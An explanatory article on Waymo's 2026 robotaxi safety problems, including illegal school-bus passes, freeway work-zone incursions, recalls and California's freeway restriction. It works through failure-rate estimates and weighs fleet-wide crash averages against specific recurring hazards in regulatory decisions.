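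None of the 19 illegal passes of stopped school buses injured anyone, so they did not raise Waymo's injury rate. Many human drivers also pass school buses illegally, and without knowing how many stopped buses Waymo's cars met, nobody can say whether they did it more often than people do. But officials could see the fault without that comparison, because the law is clear, the cars kept breaking it, and a child who steps out from behind a bus depends on every driver obeying it.

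In the next case, Waymo suspended freeway rides in May 2026, having opened them to the public in November 2025. In June it recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis after 13 incidents in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area during April and May (Curry, 2026, *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall*). *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* (Roads & Bridges) reported that the cars had passed signs for closed ramps and entered active work zones, and counted this as the sixth recall of Waymo's fleet.

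To put the problem in proportion, Waymo said its cars pass construction zones more than 10,000 times a day, according to Fox Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns*. At that rate, they would make about 610,000 passes in two months, so 13 incidents would be one per 47,000 passes.

That denominator is too broad because the incidents happened at closed freeway ramps and lanes, while the 10,000 daily passes include every construction zone, presumably many of them on ordinary city streets. If, hypothetically, only one pass in 500 involved a freeway closure, the cars met about 1,200 closures and entered roughly 1% of them. That failure rate would be alarming for a car heading towards people on foot. Anyone judging the fault needs to know how many freeway closures the cars encountered, and neither miles driven nor the total number of construction zones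 can replace that count.

### California's freeway restriction

Waymo began resuming freeway rides on 29 July, starting in Phoenix, according to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*. Two incidents in the Bay Area ended them again in November. Three cars entered the construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, and another met the highway patrol on Interstate 280, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026).

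The DMV restricted Waymo's freeway driving on 11 November. A spokesperson quoted in KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* said the cars posed an "imminent hazard" because of "recurring incursions" into places where people and equipment were working. The DMV had already imposed restrictions after similar incidents on 18 May, and Waymo had made corrections.

Under the new rules, the DMV can act at once if it finds an imminent hazard, without waiting for a crash or showing that an event rate has risen. It can reduce the fleet, shorten its hours, remove a type of road from the operational design domain or require a person in the car again. The company can ask for a hearing, which must take place within 21 days, but the restriction stays in force in the meantime.

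The California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways but let them keep carrying passengers on city streets. In 2023, by contrast, it suspended Cruise's whole driverless permit. The Waymo order covers the company's deployment and driverless-testing permits, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026), so it seems to still allow freeway tests with safety drivers.

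The state's order applied only within the state, but Waymo stopped freeway rides nationwide. It had offered them in the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). A nationwide pause makes sense if the same software drives all the cars, because a fault found in Burlingame could then appear in Phoenix.

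The November incidents show that the earlier correction did not remove the hazard, though it may still have reduced it. If the correction had cut the failure rate from 1% of freeway closures to 0.1%, and the fleet then encountered 2,000 closures, it would still have had about two more failures on average.

The three cars near Burlingame also should not count as three independent failures. If each had a separate 0.1% chance of entering the closure, all three would do so about once in a billion times. A shared cause is much more likely, such as an out-of-date map or a sign that the software misread. The incident therefore counts as one failure in an estimate of how often the software mishandles closures, though an estimate of the danger to the workers should include all three cars.

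### Acting on averages or on single hazards

Some people will see the freeway restriction as a mistake, because Waymo's cars have 82% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark. If the restriction leads passengers to drive themselves, more people could get hurt. Freeways also tend to have fewer crashes per mile than city streets, so even passengers who stay with Waymo may face more risk on the slower route. Human drivers enter work zones too, sometimes with fatal results, and the state does not close the freeways to them.

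Rough figures support this argument. Waymo's fleet drove about 35 million miles in April and May. At the rates in its current safety data, human drivers would have had about 7.5 crashes with serious injuries or deaths over that distance, and Waymo's cars about 0.4. If each of the 13 incidents carried a 1% chance of seriously injuring somebody, together they would add 0.13 to Waymo's expected total. The new total would be about 0.5, which is still 93% below the human figure.

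The same numbers can also support the DMV's position. By this estimate, one known fault would have raised the fleet's risk of serious crashes by a third. The extra risk would have fallen on the people working behind the cones, a small group who get little of the benefit. Waymo can correct a fault by changing its software, and regulators have no comparable way to correct millions of human drivers. Tolerating the fault because human drivers are worse would therefore give up an achievable safety gain.

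The average is also weaker evidence here than it looks, because Waymo's 82% comes from a comparison on surface streets, and the company has too few freeway miles for a separate one. So when the choice was made in November, there was no freeway crash rate that could settle the matter, but there was direct evidence of a failure that had come back after a correction.

A ban on all of Waymo's driving for the same reason would be much harder to defend, because it would remove millions of miles a week for which the evidence of fewer injuries is strong, to stop a hazard that the DMV could isolate. The overall rate is useful for deciding whether a service should continue at all, but a specific failure is better evidence for deciding where its cars may go and what the company has to repair first. By restricting only the affected conditions, a regulator can act early and keep most of the benefit.

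Acting on single hazards also has a weakness, because some hazards attract more attention than others. People are more likely to film and share a robotaxi among traffic cones than one with a slight tendency to brake too late, even if the late braking injures more people. California's new reports should help, because the DMV can use them to check whether the behaviour in a video is common and to look for faults that nobody filmed.

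Waymo has to give the DMV data on how it has addressed the problem, and the DMV must lift the restriction once it is satisfied, but the rules do not say how much evidence is enough. The zero-event formula could provide a target if applied to closures instead of miles. To show with 95% confidence that the cars enter fewer than 1 in 1,000 freeway closures, Waymo would need about 3,000 varied encounters without a failure. It could collect some with safety drivers and stage others on a test track, although staged closures would be useful evidence only to the extent that they resembled real ones.
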